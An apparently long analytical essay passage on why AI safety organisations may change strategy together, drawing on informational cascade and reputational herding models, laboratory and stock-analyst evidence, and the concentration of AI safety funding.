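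In January, Wiblin made an influential argument that progress would probably slow. Drawing on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, he argued that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which was expensive. He partly withdrew the argument in July, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed METR's benchmark. Redwood found that as tasks got longer, the cost of using AI rose but stayed at about 3% of the cost of hiring a person. Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark. Still, anyone who had lengthened their timelines in January because of the cost argument had shared what now looked like a modelling error.

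If each change took six months of hiring and retraining, a field that switched at every swing would have spent most of those 18 months reorganising. In early 2025 it would have cut student outreach and moved people onto plans that use existing techniques. By the autumn it would have been rebuilding the outreach, and by February 2026 it would have been cutting it again.

Under the invented payoffs used earlier, an organisation prepared for short timelines gains 3 units if timelines are short and loses 1 if they are long, and each switch subtracts 1 unit. If timelines are short, an organisation that switched three times and ended up prepared for them would gain nothing overall, even before counting the months lost, whereas one that switched once and stayed would keep 2 units. If timelines are long, the organisation that switched three times would lose 4 units, 3 from switching and 1 from being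 prepared for the wrong case.

The field probably did not behave like this. The dataset of AI safety events described earlier records only 11 changes of direction by existing organisations in more than two decades, and even if it missed many others, most organisations would still have kept their strategies. Metaculus's figures suggest one reason why a large swing in mood might leave strategies unchanged. By late July 2026, its list of questions on AGI gave October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. An organisation that planned for short timelines whenever this date fell before 2033 would have changed its plans twice in 18 months, while one with a cut-off of 2030 or 2035 would not have changed them at all.

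### The same data and different forecasts

Forecasters can draw different conclusions from the same data. During 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier, while Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later. Both groups of forecasters had access to METR's results and the same new models, so these opposite shifts suggest that the evidence alone did not determine their forecasts.

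The divergence is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters were answering different questions. A forecast can also move later just because time passes. If people always think an event is two years away, their predicted date moves a year later every year. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, a more demanding standard, moved about a year earlier between January and late July 2026, in line with the change in Wiblin's timelines.

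There is better evidence that people interpret the same progress differently. Wiblin identifies four uncertainties that separate those who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it 15 or more years later. Two are how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, and whether current training methods can supply abilities such as original insight. The other two are whether practice on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on messy ones, and whether a shortage of computer chips would hold back automated research. METR's chart does not settle any of these questions.

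A wide range of forecasts does not prove that their errors are independent. One forecaster may expect AGI in 2029 and another in 2040. If a flawed measurement makes both move their dates a year earlier, they have made the same mistake but still disagree by 11 years. Correlated switching depends on whether organisations' views move together, and two organisations with very different timelines may both be close to their switching thresholds.

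### Why agreement can confirm little

Suppose a director thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and hears three forecasts, each of which is twice as likely to appear if timelines are short. If the forecasts are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and the director should put the probability of short timelines at 89%. If all three restate one chart, they count as one forecast, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 67%. A director who does not know that the forecasts share a source will be much too confident.

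*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that research communities tend to make this mistake. As scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, they understand and trust each other's work more. Their results also agree more often, partly because they repeat the same assumptions. This agreement makes them more certain but adds less independent confirmation. The philosopher William Wimsatt called the result "illusory robustness". The paper is about science in general and does not study AI forecasters, but forecasters who build on METR's data fit its description closely.

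They distinguish between repeating a study with the same methods and data, repeating it with the same methods but new data, and reaching the same conclusion with different methods and data. The last is the strongest confirmation. The reanalyses by Fithian and ErnestScribbler are closer to the first, so they can reveal mistakes in METR's statistics but not whether success on METR's tasks predicts success at real work.

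Naam attempted something closer to the third by comparing the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, and Anthropic is the company where METR found progress accelerating. Naam and METR may therefore have measured different companies as well as different kinds of work.

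Most benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, and comparing several of them would not remove any error this causes. Less convenient tests might help. Andon Labs, which puts AI models in charge of real businesses, gave one a café in Stockholm to run. The model hired two baristas and obtained an electricity supply, but it sometimes failed to order food, and about $16,000 of the café's $18,000 was gone after two months. Wiblin notes that most new cafés run by people fail too, and one café is a tiny sample. But this test's errors as a measure of AI progress are unlikely to be the same as METR's. By the formula above, a rough indicator like this can add more to what a field knows than another careful forecast based on the same chart.

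People usually trust evidence more when they understand the method behind it. Duede and Evans consider some shared methods necessary because researchers could not otherwise judge each other's work. An AI safety organisation can read METR's code and task descriptions and compare its results across dozens of models, but it has little basis for judging a café. Every organisation in the field may therefore have good reasons to rely mainly on METR.

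## Informational cascades between organisations

Organisations also copy each other because they reasonably assume that a respected organisation had good reasons for its decision. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can lead a whole group into a mistake that its members had enough combined evidence to avoid.

### Decisions made in a queue

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. Suppose the people are safety organisations and the behaviour is leaving technical research for policy work. Switching is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each organisation has a *private signal*, which is evidence the others do not see, such as its own unpublished experiments. Each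 signal is correct 70% of the time, and errors are independent. Each organisation sees what every earlier one did, but not why.

The first organisation has only its own signal, so it follows that signal, and everyone can infer the signal from its decision. Suppose it switches. If the second organisation's signal also favours switching, it switches too. If the second organisation's signal favours staying, the two signals cancel out and it chooses at random, with equal probability of switching or staying.

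The third organisation now sees that the first two have switched. It knows that the first had a favourable signal and that the second probably did, although the second may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. Together, these decisions imply odds of about 3 to 1 that switching is right. An unfavourable signal of its own would cut those odds to 1.3 to 1, so the third organisation should switch whatever its signal. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and faces the same choice, as does every organisation after it. This is an *informational cascade*, a run of decisions in which each newcomer rationally copies earlier decisions and ignores its own private signal. If the first two organisations had made different choices, their signals would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

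Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar result and illustrated it with two restaurants. A hundred diners choose in turn, all starting from the belief that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better than restaurant B. The first diner has a private signal that favours A and goes there, while the other 99 have signals that favour B. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so the second diner relies on the shared belief and also goes to A. The other 98 follow. If the second diner had always acted on their own signal, the third would have gone to B and so would everyone else. Copying did not make the second diner worse off, but it kept later diners from learning that the second diner's signal favoured B.

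### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose that switching is in fact right. The first two organisations both switch with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595,

where the second term covers a second organisation that has a misleading signal and tosses a coin. They both stay with probability

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195.

In the remaining 21% of cases, the first two organisations choose differently, and the next two start again with the same probabilities. The chance that a cascade is wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. Cascades usually start quickly, and the chance that none has started after ten decisions is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

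An organisation that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so each gains a little by watching them. But if 50 organisations pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong about one time in 600.

| Accuracy of each signal | Wrong when acting alone | Wrong in a cascade | Wrong when 50 signals are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 8% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 0.2% |
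| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

The 25% figure assumes that organisations with evenly balanced evidence flip a coin. If they always followed their own signals instead, two switches would reveal two favourable signals, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to 0.09/0.58, or 16%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since 1992, uses similar reasoning to explain why some overconfidence can help a group. A person who trusts their own evidence slightly too much acts on it, which reveals it to everyone who decides later.

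Banerjee's full model is closer to research because it has many options and only one is right. A large enough group of people choosing independently will almost certainly include someone who picks the right option, but if they choose in sequence and watch each other, the chance that nobody ever picks it does not fall to zero as the group grows. A cascade can therefore do more harm to a field that needs only one successful approach than the error rates in the table suggest.

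### Why cascades break easily

A cascade can rest on the same two decisions whether it includes three organisations or a thousand. A small piece of public news, even one less informative than a single private signal, may make the next organisation consult its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 farmers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. None grew it in 1945, and 60% did by 1947. By 1949 the figure had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

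Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. Suppose that after a hundred decisions there is a 10% chance that the better of two options is redrawn at random. Half of those redraws would give the same answer as before, so the better option changes only 5% of the time. According to the 2021 survey, the crowd's behaviour reverses a little over 9% of the time. Each new AI model gives people in AI safety a reason to wonder whether the situation has changed, so some reversals in a cascade there would have no basis in the facts.

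Public information usually helps once a cascade has started. With signals that are 75% accurate, the crowd has settled on the right choice by the thousandth decision 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if on average one extra signal becomes public over those thousand decisions, and to 98% if ten do.

However, public information can do harm if it arrives before anyone has decided. Suppose private signals are 70% accurate and someone first publishes an indicator that is 72% accurate. Every organisation should then follow the indicator, even against its own signal, and the field is wrong 28% of the time, compared with 25% without the indicator. An indicator that is only 65% accurate would do better, because it would only break ties that organisations would otherwise settle by tossing a coin, and the field would be wrong 21% of the time. An indicator accurate enough for everyone to follow it against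 their own signals helps only if it is more than about 75% accurate. METR's time horizons may well be that accurate, since few organisations can measure AI progress nearly as well themselves. But organisations are then less likely to act on anything they know that METR doesn't, and others are less likely to learn it from their decisions.

A well-informed organisation that moves first has the same effect as a public indicator. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, guarded against this by having judges vote in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

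### Waiting for somebody else to move

Real organisations can choose when to decide, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this gives everyone a reason to wait and learn from whoever goes first. To calculate the size of that incentive, suppose switching gains half a unit if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. An organisation with a favourable signal that is right 70% of the time can expect to gain 0.2 units by switching now.

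If it can first watch two others act on their own signals, there is a 37% chance that both switch, which would leave it 93% confident. There is a 42% chance that they differ, which would leave it at 70%, and a 21% chance that both stay, in which case it should stay too. Its expected gain becomes

0.37 × 0.427 + 0.42 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.242.

It should therefore wait if the delay costs less than 0.042 units, about a fifth of what it would gain by moving at once.

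If every organisation reasons like this, none of them switches and there are no decisions to learn from, even though most may have private reasons to switch. Suppose two organisations out of ten have grants about to expire and must decide immediately. If both act on their signals and switch, the other eight should all switch as soon as they see it, whatever their own signals were. Eight of the ten decisions would then be based on the first two organisations' signals, and there would be a 16% chance that all ten organisations were wrong. An observer would see a long quiet period and then a rush, and might mistakenly conclude that strong new evidence had appeared.

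### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by paying people to guess correctly which of two urns was in use. Participants announced their guesses in turn, each after privately seeing one draw from the urn and hearing the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory allowed them, but each round had only six guesses, so the experiment showed little about whether cascades would last.

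Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 20 or 40 people in each sequence in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. The participants were mostly students at Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles. Each drew one ball from an urn in which either five or six of the nine balls were the colour that indicated the right answer. Everyone saw each guess on a screen as it was made. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 10 cents.

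In sequences this long, the theory predicts a permanent cascade almost every time. Only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people had a cascade that lasted to the end, and only 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. Cascades formed, broke and formed again, on average between three and eight times per sequence depending on the treatment. Of the participants who broke a cascade, 84% had a private draw that contradicted it. People whose evidence was evenly balanced followed their own draw 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Goeree and colleagues explained the results better by assuming that people make mistakes and give their own draw too much weight compared with earlier guesses.

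This stubbornness helped the group because it kept revealing new evidence. When a wrong cascade broke, the next was right in just over 21% of cases, whereas a right cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than early ones. But nearly four in five broken wrong cascades were followed by another wrong one, so a crowd that has started to doubt itself can easily return to its mistake. Cascades also broke less often when people had better evidence. In one extra session with signals right three quarters of the time, 28 of 30 lasted.

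A director who backs an unpopular strategy may risk their standing, a larger stake than the 90 cents a student risks by backing their own draw. Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the others, where they also observed substantial cascades. Laboratory results without such rewards may therefore overstate how readily directors would depart from the majority.

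### Published reasons and borrowed opinions

AI safety differs from the model because its organisations often publish their reasons as well as their actions. MIRI explained why it had lost hope in technical solutions, and ARIA's Dalrymple explained which capabilities he no longer needed to fund. Readers can discount arguments they doubt and publish any contrary evidence they have. When all signals are public, the contrary ones accumulate and eventually overturn an early mistake. MIRI had also abandoned its earlier research programme because of its own results, so it was acting on private evidence rather than copying others.

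Organisations can also change strategy gradually. In the basic model, an organisation that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure do the same thing, so observers can't tell how sure each one is. An organisation that moves two of its 20 staff into policy work reveals more about the strength of its evidence than one that must move everybody or nobody. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades do not occur if actions respond to every small change in belief. Hiring and retraining are not that fine-grained, but the gradual shifts common in AI safety should still make cascades less likely.

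The model fits better where people cannot share their evidence. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and confidential results, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's November report. An outsider could see that 1,171 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but not most of what they knew. The signatures might reflect hundreds of separate observations, or far fewer if the names already on the list reassured later signatories.

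Publishing reasons also helps less when the reasons are other people's conclusions. Jamie Bernardi complained to McLean about this kind of deference, saying that the field relied on the judgement of a few people. Deferring is often sensible for an individual organisation. A small charity without forecasters will probably do better to adopt a specialist's timeline than to invent one.

Double counting also occurs when several forecasts restate one chart, but here it can mislead even the forecaster who supplied the original opinion. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds and has evidence that favours short timelines by 3 to 1, which gives a probability of 75%. Two organisations with no evidence of their own adopt this figure and announce it. If the forecaster then treats their announcements as independent evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. The two organisations may notice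 that the forecaster has become more confident and raise their own figures, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The organisations could prevent this by publishing what their own evidence suggests separately from what they believe after listening to others. In the example, the three would report odds of 3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 1, and anyone who multiplied these would get the correct 3 to 1. This works only if people can separate their own evidence from other people's views, which is hard after years of talking to the same colleagues.

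### How physicists moved into dark matter

Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, studied how a much larger group of researchers changed direction. The Large Hadron Collider, the biggest particle accelerator, had found only what existing theory predicted, while new instruments were creating research opportunities in astrophysics. Gautheron used the wording of 186,162 abstracts to estimate how 2,094 high-energy physicists divided their attention between 15 research areas in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019.

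Attention to most areas was very stable, but attention to dark matter doubled. Much of the increase came from physicists who had studied neutrinos or the electroweak force. Physicists tended to move where they had less to learn. They seldom moved between two areas if few people were already expert in both, and the correlation between this gap in knowledge and the estimated difficulty of moving was 0.76. The shift happened gradually over many years.

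Shared training can reduce a field's diversity even if nobody copies anyone. The astronomical observations that suggest dark matter might instead be explained by modified gravity, the idea that gravity behaves differently from what physicists assume. Gautheron suggests that particle physicists chose dark matter largely because it was a natural extension of their earlier work, whereas modified gravity would have made little use of their skills. AI safety researchers may face similar choices. Someone who studies how AI models work internally can move into verifying a slowdown more easily than into lobbying for one, and so can most of their colleagues.

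Physicists also tended to move towards areas where they had collaborators, especially when the new area was far from their own. Those with more varied collaborators changed more, while those with larger networks changed less. Together, the personal characteristics Gautheron measured explained only 17% of the variation in how much people changed. The sample included only people who had published at least five papers in each period, so it missed anyone who left the field. Gautheron warns against drawing strong causal conclusions, since adventurous people might both seek out varied collaborators and change topics more often.

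### Telling copying from a common response

A physicist who follows collaborators into dark matter may be copying them, may have gained the skills to move from them, or may be reacting, as they did, to the same disappointing results from the accelerator. Economists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, a term coined by Charles Manski. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work would have the same difficulty telling whether a person was moving their reflection or the reflection was moving the person.

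A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Let *s* be the share of organisations that switch after some event, *d* the share that the event persuades directly, and *b* the strength of copying, so that each extra percentage point of switching in the field draws in another *b* points. Then

*s* = *d* + *bs*, which gives *s* = *d* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose that 60% of organisations switch after the event. The event may have persuaded all of them directly, with no copying (*d* = 60%, *b* = 0), or it may have persuaded only 30% directly, with copying doubling the total (*d* = 30%, *b* = 0.5).

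The order in which organisations switch is only weak evidence that some followed others, since a late switcher may just have taken longer to read the same information. Goeree and colleagues point out that almost any sequence of choices in a cascade game is consistent with the basic theory for some set of private signals, if an observer sees only the actions.

An event that reaches only some organisations is more informative. Suppose that half of them receive a confidential briefing. Without copying, 60% of the briefed organisations would switch and none of the others would. With the copying in the second case, 45% of the briefed organisations and 15% of the others would switch. If organisations with no briefing and no other new evidence switched, that would suggest they were responding to the briefed ones.

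Records of what people believed before they saw others act would also help. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. This made it possible to separate true cascades, in which people disregard their own evidence, from herds, in which people act alike but may still be using theirs. A safety organisation could keep a similar dated record of its timelines and preferred strategy, written before it reads other groups' plans. The counts of staff, grants and changes of direction since 2023 cover only what organisations did. Without a record of their earlier beliefs, we cannot tell from those counts how much of the growth in governance work came from copying.

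## Reputation and funding as pressures to move together

In an informational cascade, an organisation copies others because it thinks they are probably right. A director may also copy a decision they privately doubt because of what their board, a future employer or a funder would think if they refused. This is *reputational herding*, in which people follow others because being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong with others. Funding can also lead organisations to change strategy together, even when nobody's reputation is at stake, since those that share a funder may have to change strategy when the funder does.

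### A model of two directors

In the standard model, from Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may imitate each other's investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for each manager.

The managers could be two directors of safety organisations. Each is equally likely to be able or weak, and nobody, including the directors, knows which. An able director's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and a weak director's 50% of the time. At the start, a switch to policy work is as likely to be right as wrong. The first director has evidence for switching and switches. The second has evidence against it, and cares only about looking able once everyone knows whether switching was right.

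The most important assumption is that able directors tend to receive the same evidence, so they are right or wrong together. In the extreme case, two able directors never disagree, so any disagreement proves that at least one of them is weak. That leaves three equally likely possibilities (only the first is able, only the second is, or neither is). A second director who openly disagrees therefore has a one-in-three chance of being able, down from one in two before the disagreement.

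The table gives the probability that observers would assign to the second director being able, if they took every decision at face value.

| Second director's decision | Able directors receive the same evidence | Able directors' evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% | 62% |
| Right, alone | 53% | 62% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% | 29% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% | 29% |

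Because the two pieces of evidence conflict, the second director still thinks switching has an even chance of being right. With shared evidence, the second director's expected reputation is 33% for staying put (the average of 53% and 13%) and about 56% for copying (the average of 65% and 46%), so the second director switches.

Observers who understand this will stop treating agreement as a sign of ability, so the copier's reputation will stay at 50%. An honest disagreement would lower it to 33%, so the second organisation will keep copying the first, and observers will learn nothing from its agreement.

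### What happens without shared evidence

If able directors' evidence is independent, observers judge the second director only on whether they were right. Staying and copying then both give the second director an expected reputation of 45%, so there is no reason to copy. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding occurs only if able managers' errors are at least partly correlated.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case. In the example, it requires that switching started with exactly an even chance of being right. If everyone had instead started by thinking the chance was 60%, the second director's evidence would cancel the first's and leave it at 60%. Copying would then give an expected reputation of 48% and staying 42%, even with independent evidence. The logic is the same as for Banerjee's diners, who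 fell back on a slight shared preference for one restaurant. Ottaviani and Sørensen also proved that reputational herding always starts in a long enough queue of managers with independent evidence.

The copying can harm the organisation as well as waste information. Suppose a correct switch gains it 1 unit and a mistaken one loses it 2. With a 60% chance of being right, the second organisation can expect

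0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

units from switching, so it should stay. Its director switches anyway, because observers give credit for being right and do not ask how much a mistake would cost.

Directors are less likely to copy when they have private reasons to think themselves able, such as a record of good forecasts that nobody else has noticed. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, with the numbers above and even starting odds, a director who is less than 55% likely to be able will copy, and one who is more than 67% likely to be able will disagree openly, whether or not able directors share evidence. Between those two figures, the choice depends on whether able directors share evidence. Confidence also has a drawback, because some directors who doubt their own ability will contradict the first mover just to look confident.

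AI safety probably meets Scharfstein and Stein's condition, because well-informed directors read the same METR results and forecasts. Unlike in the model, boards and funders usually have to judge directors years before anyone knows whether a strategy was right, and until then agreement with other directors is one of the few signs of ability available. If observers judged the two directors in the example before the outcome was known, the second would have a reputation of 54% after agreeing with the first and 45% after disagreeing, even with independent evidence and 50-50 starting odds. With shared evidence, the figures would be 60% and 33%.

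### Evidence from stock analysts

Stock analysts are convenient for testing the theory because their forecasts of companies' earnings can be checked against the figures the companies later report. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, after allowing for accuracy, over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. As the theory predicts, inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often.

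Inexperienced analysts might also stay near the consensus because they know less, a sensible choice unrelated to reputation. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that boldness increased with an analyst's experience, past accuracy and size of employer. That fits either explanation, since such analysts have both better information and more secure careers. The dismissals of bold analysts are harder to explain by information alone, because the comparison controls for forecast accuracy, but employers may have seen other weaknesses in these analysts that the data did not record.

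Accuracy still affected analysts' careers. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move to a less prestigious house, and extremely accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move to a better one. Analysts who follow the crowd into error therefore also take a career risk. AI safety has no equivalent of quarterly earnings to check forecasts against, so this restraint on herding is probably weaker there.

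Employers also rewarded analysts for being more optimistic than the consensus. After controlling for accuracy, analysts who were often more optimistic than their colleagues were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Hong and Kubik attribute this to optimists helping brokerage houses sell shares. Accuracy mattered less for analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer had helped to issue, and less in the boom of 1996–2000 than in the decade before. Career pressure can therefore push a whole profession towards views that suit its employers, whatever the consensus is.

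Something similar may happen inside AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. The process affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wanted to spend months on a paper they could not publish. These are two people's accounts of one company, and they don't show how much research changed.

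### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Prominent researchers can influence a field's direction without giving orders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines research areas in the life sciences where one of 452 leading scientists had died while still active. Because a scientist's death is unrelated to how promising their research area is, changes in who works there afterwards are good evidence of the scientist's influence.

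The dead scientists' collaborators published less than their counterparts in similar areas whose leaders had survived, while people who had never worked with the dead scientists published about 8% more. Many of these additional papers came from newcomers to the area and drew on different earlier work, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge leaders who were still alive.

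Few of the scientists had directly controlled grants or journals when they died, so outsiders' reluctance to enter seems to have had more to do with the scientists' standing than with formal power. But outsiders were slower to enter where a scientist's former collaborators did control grants or journals. Reputation and funding are hard to separate when a leader's admirers also decide on grants.

The life sciences are much larger than AI safety and have many more sources of money. An outsider deterred from one area of biology can usually find another. If many people in AI safety rely on the judgement of a few, the same reluctance could keep newcomers out of most of the field.

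### When the funder's threshold replaces everyone else's

A shared funder can make organisations switch together even if none of them knows what the others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it on learning that they had decided against it. An organisation that changes course because it lost its grant is not herding by this definition, because it would have done so without knowing what the others had decided.

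Suppose ten organisations would each leave technical research for policy once the probability of short timelines reached a certain threshold, and their thresholds are 35%, 40%, 45% and so on up to 80%. If they all fund themselves and the shared estimate rises from 49% to 50%, the number that have switched goes from three to four.

Now suppose that one funder supports all the organisations except those with thresholds of 40% and 70%, and that it pays only for technical research below 50% and only for policy work from 50% upwards. The number of organisations that have switched then jumps from one at 49% to nine at 50%, although only the funder has changed its mind, and its view of timelines has moved by one percentage point. The funder has held back two organisations that wanted to switch earlier and hurried five that wanted to wait.

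Real funders are less rigid, and most would let a grant run to its end. They may also fund both kinds of work at once. Yet organisations can adjust before a funder refuses anyone, if they guess what it wants and write their proposals to match. An observer would then see many organisations volunteering for the new strategy and might mistake their enthusiasm for independent support. By contrast, EA Funds was open about narrowing its biosecurity and nuclear grants in 2026.

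### The concentration of AI safety funding

For most of the field's history, one donor has been far larger than the rest. According to the dataset of AI safety events described earlier, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI made up more than two thirds of the 2017 total.

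The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second large donor in 2022, giving AI safety an estimated $32 million between February and August. FTX collapsed in November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money they had already received. Redwood Research received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX in 2022. For 2023, the dataset records only $5.3 million, all from Open Philanthropy. Grants often cover more than one year, so Redwood's budget may have fallen less than these figures imply. The collapse hit many organisations in the same month, for a reason unrelated to AI or the quality of their work.

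On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and reorganised itself into 13 funds that accept money from many donors. Until then it had relied mainly on one donor, the foundation Good Ventures. The change makes its income less dependent on a single source, but may do little to bring more independent judgement to funding decisions. The funds are divided by subject, so an AI safety organisation can't apply to all 13. And if ten donors give to the same fund and its staff choose the grants, the donors add money without adding their own judgements about what to fund.

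Government money has grown quickly since 2023. The dataset attributes $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million to ARIA, $36.5 million to Canada, $20 million to the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million to Australia. Together these make up about 40% of the $764 million in itemised grants it records from 2005 to mid-2026. Even if one donor had supplied all the rest, the *effective number* of funders, calculated in the same way as the effective number of strategies, would be 2.4. The true figure is higher because several philanthropic funders shared the rest.

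The dataset's conclusion that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023 may be too strong. The dataset has about $335 million in itemised grants for 2024 to mid-2026, with governments and other new funders in the lead. If these funders gave more than half, all the older philanthropic funders together gave less than $168 million. Yet Transformer reports that by about the end of 2025 Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Either the dataset misses many of Coefficient Giving's grants or the two sources define the field differently. The British figure also includes the government's own taskforce, and nonprofits cannot apply for money that an institute spends on its own staff. For many independent organisations, Coefficient Giving may still be as important as before.

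Venture investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. They expect a return, so they favour work that somebody will buy. A start-up that monitors AI systems for business customers might suit them, whereas theoretical work such as MIRI's agent foundations research would not.

### What additional funders contribute

Additional funders can protect a field in two ways. They may reach different conclusions about AI, so that one funder's mistake does not spread to all the others. Or they may reach the same conclusions but respond differently because they have different aims, rules or thresholds.

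The first kind of protection looks fairly weak. ARIA has its own budget, but it changed its plans partly because of METR's measurements, which Coefficient Giving's staff can also read. By the formula used earlier, ten funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent judgements.

Personal ties make a high correlation more plausible, because a nonprofit, a government body and a funder that are formally separate may be drawing on the same conversations. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from 80,000 Hours and from two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, previously worked at OpenAI, now leads safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. None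 of this suggests misconduct, and Transformer's interviewees generally thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith.

The second kind of protection is stronger. A venture investor who agrees with Coefficient Giving about timelines will still keep paying for a product that sells. A government institute has a mandate and a budget cycle, and neither changes when a forecast moves by a year. These funders can still fail for their own reasons. In 2025 the British and American institutes replaced "safety" in their names with "security" and "standards" respectively. The new names do not prove that the work changed, but if a change of political mood was behind both, organisations that depend on governments share a risk that privately funded ones do not.

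### Insularity and the protection of unpopular work

Transformer's article argues that close ties among AI safety researchers let a few ideas dominate the field. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share funders, offices, homes and friends, and many publish on their own forums instead of in academic journals. When the AI professor David Krueger asked non-academic researchers why they avoided those journals, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

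Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the current pace of AI. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a new research team, found it much easier to assess people he already knew. Bypassing conferences and recruiting acquaintances save time, but they also make it less likely that somebody with different assumptions will read the work or join the team.

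Mechanistic interpretability is Transformer's main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote more cheerfully that academics had joined in because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza.

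Recorded grants alone can't explain the surge in interpretability papers. The dataset records only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and the number of papers is about 37 times what that sum would predict. Researchers may have followed Anthropic's reputation or thought the research was promising, and they may have relied on salaries and general grants that the dataset does not label as interpretability funding. In governance, by contrast, funding came before publications. If funders controlled every change of direction, both patterns would probably not appear.

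A large funder can also shelter people from the pressure to conform. Open Philanthropy, for instance, gave the grant that founded CSET three years before ChatGPT, when other grants for AI governance were tiny. With five years of funding, CSET's staff did not have to persuade a sceptical field every year that policy mattered. In Scharfstein and Stein's terms, a funder that commits before the evidence arrives gives directors less reason to care how a disagreement looks in the meantime.

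Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, and Transformer published its criticism anyway. We can't tell from this one case how many grantees have kept similar criticism to themselves.

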